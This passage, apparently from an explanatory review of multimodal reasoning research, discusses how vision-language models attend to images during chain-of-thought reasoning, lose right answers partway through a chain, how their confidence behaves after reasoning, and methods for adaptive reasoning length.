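Declining attention to the image is therefore not a sign of trouble in itself. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that generated tokens attend strongly to the image only for the first few tens of tokens, after which the model relies increasingly on its own text. This pattern, like the decline in visual reflection that Jin and colleagues found, would be expected if a model first describes the image and then reasons from its description. Attention can also be poor without declining. Li (2026), in *Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks*,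 an unfinished project, describes irregular bursts of attention during CoT that don't concentrate on the images relevant to the question.

According to *Seeing but Not Believing*, models often attend to the right evidence in their deeper layers and still answer incorrectly. More attention to that evidence wouldn't help in those cases.

A model that relies on its written reasoning instead of the image can be misled if that reasoning is wrong. Osaka and colleagues counted a reply as sufficient only if its colours were correct, so their result shows that accurate written reasoning can replace the image. When the reasoning contains a false sentence, the answer usually follows it, as in Zhang's experiments on overlapping shapes.

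Long chains often contain sentences such as "let me check the figure again", but these are poor evidence that the model has used the image again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* tested this by letting models reason about an image, then replacing it with a similar one that had a different meaning. The test used 800 pairs of images, mostly from mathematical benchmarks. Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and ERNIE-VL overwhelmingly missed the change, and accuracy fell by up to 60%. However, some frontier models did follow a changed image in Zhang's tests.

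### Right answers that get lost

A model that reads the image correctly may still reach the right answer and then reason its way to a wrong one. Caldarella and colleagues measured how often this happens in five open reasoning models on six benchmarks. They had each model write its full chain of reasoning, then split the chain into steps at the line breaks. Before the first step and after every step, they added the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and had the model fill in a final answer. This showed what the model would have answered if it had stopped there.

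The table gives the results for one of the models, MM-Eureka, on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Immediate answer | Full reasoning | Right at some point | Right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (diagrams) | 82.1% | 82.8% | 87.8% | 5.0% |
| MMStar (general) | 60.3% | 64.0% | 71.6% | 7.6% |
| VMCBench (general) | 75.8% | 76.4% | 86.0% | 9.6% |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 67.9% | 72.8% | 82.4% | 9.6% |
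| MathVerse (mathematics) | 38.6% | 48.2% | 59.5% | 11.3% |

Across all benchmarks, the models went from a right answer to a wrong one on about 10% of questions. Full reasoning still did better than an immediate answer in nearly every case, with the largest gains in mathematics, so these losses don't justify turning reasoning off. On diagrams and general questions, though, reasoning made the responses longer but improved accuracy only a little.

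The fourth column shows what a perfect stopping rule would achieve, and is always the sum of the two columns beside it. Caldarella and colleagues stress that stopping at the right time would help more than the models' training for reasoning did. But their rule is an oracle that requires knowing the right answer, and it gives credit for lucky guesses. A model that guessed afresh among four options at ten points in a chain would be right at least once 94% of the time, and would usually "lose" the answer afterwards. Real chains don't change answers that often, but longer ones have more chances to reach the right answer by accident.

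Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions, but among questions that a model had right at some point, it lost the answer on 11% of those with options and 24% of those without. This is reasonable evidence against guessing as the main explanation. It isn't decisive, because the questions without options probably come mostly from the mathematical sets, which tend to have longer chains and harder questions.

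They also found that after a model first reached the right answer, its chance of still being right fell to about 20% over the next 100 steps. Part of this decline is surely due to selection, because easy questions drop out of the calculation early and a model that continues for another 100 steps is likely to be working on a question that is hard for it.

### Why the answers change

Caldarella and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, label the main error in 4,842 chains by comparing the last point at which the answer was right with the finished chain. Averaged over all combinations of model and benchmark, 45% of the errors were visual, 46% were logical and 9% were calculation errors.

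In one visual error, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then wrote that "on the right side, there are 2 bricks missing" and changed its answer to five. It added the counts correctly, but one of them was wrong. In a logical error, the model had to say which animal would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It first chose krill, the right answer, then switched to herring, even though it wrote that herring would increase.

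The mix of errors depended on the task. On the diagrams in AI2D, an average of 53% of errors were visual and fewer than 1% were calculation errors. On MathVerse, 28% were visual, 15% were calculation errors and 58% were logical. The logical category is very broad, since it includes any unjustified change of answer that doesn't involve the image or a number. The shares also depend on one model's judgement.

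Text-only models also lose right answers, so losing track of the image can't be the only cause. Qwen3 had the right answer at some point on 77.9% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but ended with it on 55.8%. Its chains averaged 125 steps, which again gave it more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

### Confidence after reasoning

If a model's confidence fell whenever reasoning led it from a right answer to a wrong one, users could discard its low-confidence answers. Welch and colleagues tested whether confidence is still useful after reasoning. They ranked a model's answers by confidence, removed the least confident ones first, and measured how quickly the error rate fell. Their main score compares the result with that of a perfect ranking, which would remove every wrong answer before any right one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores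 about 0, regardless of the model's accuracy.

They compared several kinds of confidence. The simplest is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. For self-reported confidence, they ask the model whether its own answer is correct, and the score is the probability of "yes" compared with "no". For agreement, the model answers ten times, and the score is the share of answers that match the most common one. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B follow, with direct answering first and CoT second.

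| Benchmark | Accuracy | Answer probability | Self-reported | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |
| MMMU-Pro (screenshots) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |

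On MathVista and MMMU-Pro, CoT made the model more accurate but its answer probabilities a much worse guide to which answers were right. The effect was even stronger in the reasoning version. On MathVista, that version's score for answer probability was 0.01, so ranking its answers by probability was essentially random.

Welch and colleagues call the cause implicit answer conditioning. If a model has misread the station clock and written "so 5 minutes remain", it will assign almost all the probability to A, because that letter fits the sentence before it. After a correct reading, the probability of B would be just as high, so the probability of the chosen letter no longer helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

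They tested this on 3,900 OK-VQA answers by masking every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputing the answer's probability. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answering. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Accuracy couldn't change, since the answers stayed the same. Chain length doesn't explain the inflated confidence. Longer chains went with slightly lower confidence, probably because models write more on hard questions.

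Agreement holds up better because, as in majority voting, misreadings that differ between samples lead to different answers, even when each chain ends with very high confidence. But agreement would not reveal a misreading that recurs in every sample, which may be why it became less useful for identifying pet breeds. That result is an exception to the claim by Welch and colleagues that agreement remains reliable across all their datasets. Measuring agreement also requires generating several long chains for each question.

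### Choosing when to think

To shorten overlong chains, Caldarella and colleagues tried ending each one once the model's answer had stayed the same for several steps in a row. Stopping after five such steps halved the average length but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two lowered it to 63.2%. Some chains evidently need the extra steps to correct an answer that is stable but wrong.

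They also report that models lost right answers more often when stopped early, on 18.4% of questions with the five-step limit compared with 10.1% without it. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures, because the two together would mean that the shortened chains reached the right answer at some point on 82.7% of questions and the full chains on only 76.6%. The drop in accuracy is therefore the safer evidence.

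Training a model to choose between a quick answer and a longer one works better. DualMind-VLM, which was trained this way, averaged 11 steps in the same tests, less than half as many as VL-Rethinker, with almost the same accuracy (66.3% against 66.6%).

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ThinkWise* that more reasoning is worth encouraging only if the model has drawn on the image enough to have something reliable to reason about. During reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question. The reward for each attempt depends on whether the answer is right, how long the chain is compared with the other attempts, how hard the question is, and how much the model attends to the image early in the chain.

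For example, suppose the model gets a question right a quarter of the time, and one attempt is 1.5 times the average length. The length part of that attempt's reward, before weighting, would be as follows.

| Attention to the image | Answer | Length reward | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Right | −0.50 | Keep correct reasoning short |
| Strong | Wrong | +0.38 | Keep working on a hard question |
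| Weak | Right | −0.44 | Don't reward a long chain that may not rest on the image |
| Weak | Wrong | 0 | No reason to write more |

A right answer also earns a separate reward of 1, plus a bonus if attention to the image was strong. Zhou and colleagues report that, in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, this method balances accuracy and length better than other reinforcement-learning methods.

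The weak point is their measure of attention, which adds up all attention to the image regardless of where in the image it goes. Peng and colleagues found that the heads with the most attention to the image also tended to spread it most widely, with correlations above 0.9 in all five models they checked. An attempt could therefore count as strong even if the model attended to the wrong part of the image. Attempts are also rated weak or strong relative to other attempts at the same question, so if a model neglected the image every time, most of its attempts would still count as strong.

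### Putting the image into the reasoning

Some methods add visual information to the chain of thought instead of adjusting its length. ICoT inserts image patches between the written steps. CCoT organises the reasoning around a structured description of the objects in the image and their relationships. Peng and colleagues compared both methods with the ordinary output of Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Method | HaloQuest | HallusionBench | MMStar |
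|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 53.8% | 55.1% | 52.4% |
| ICoT (image patches) | 47.9% | 48.4% | 42.3% |
| CCoT (objects and relations) | 29.3% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Corrected attention | 54.5% | 57.1% | 51.1% |

Both methods lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks. CCoT lost 24 points on HaloQuest, possibly because listing objects gives a model more chances to name something that isn't there. Peng and colleagues ran both methods as baselines for their own, so they may not have found the best settings for them. Still, the result is consistent with Zhang's finding that showing the image again after the reasoning added less than a point.

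Repeating patches the model has already processed adds no new detail. A cropping tool can add detail if the model crops the right place, because a small object covers more visual tokens once it is enlarged.
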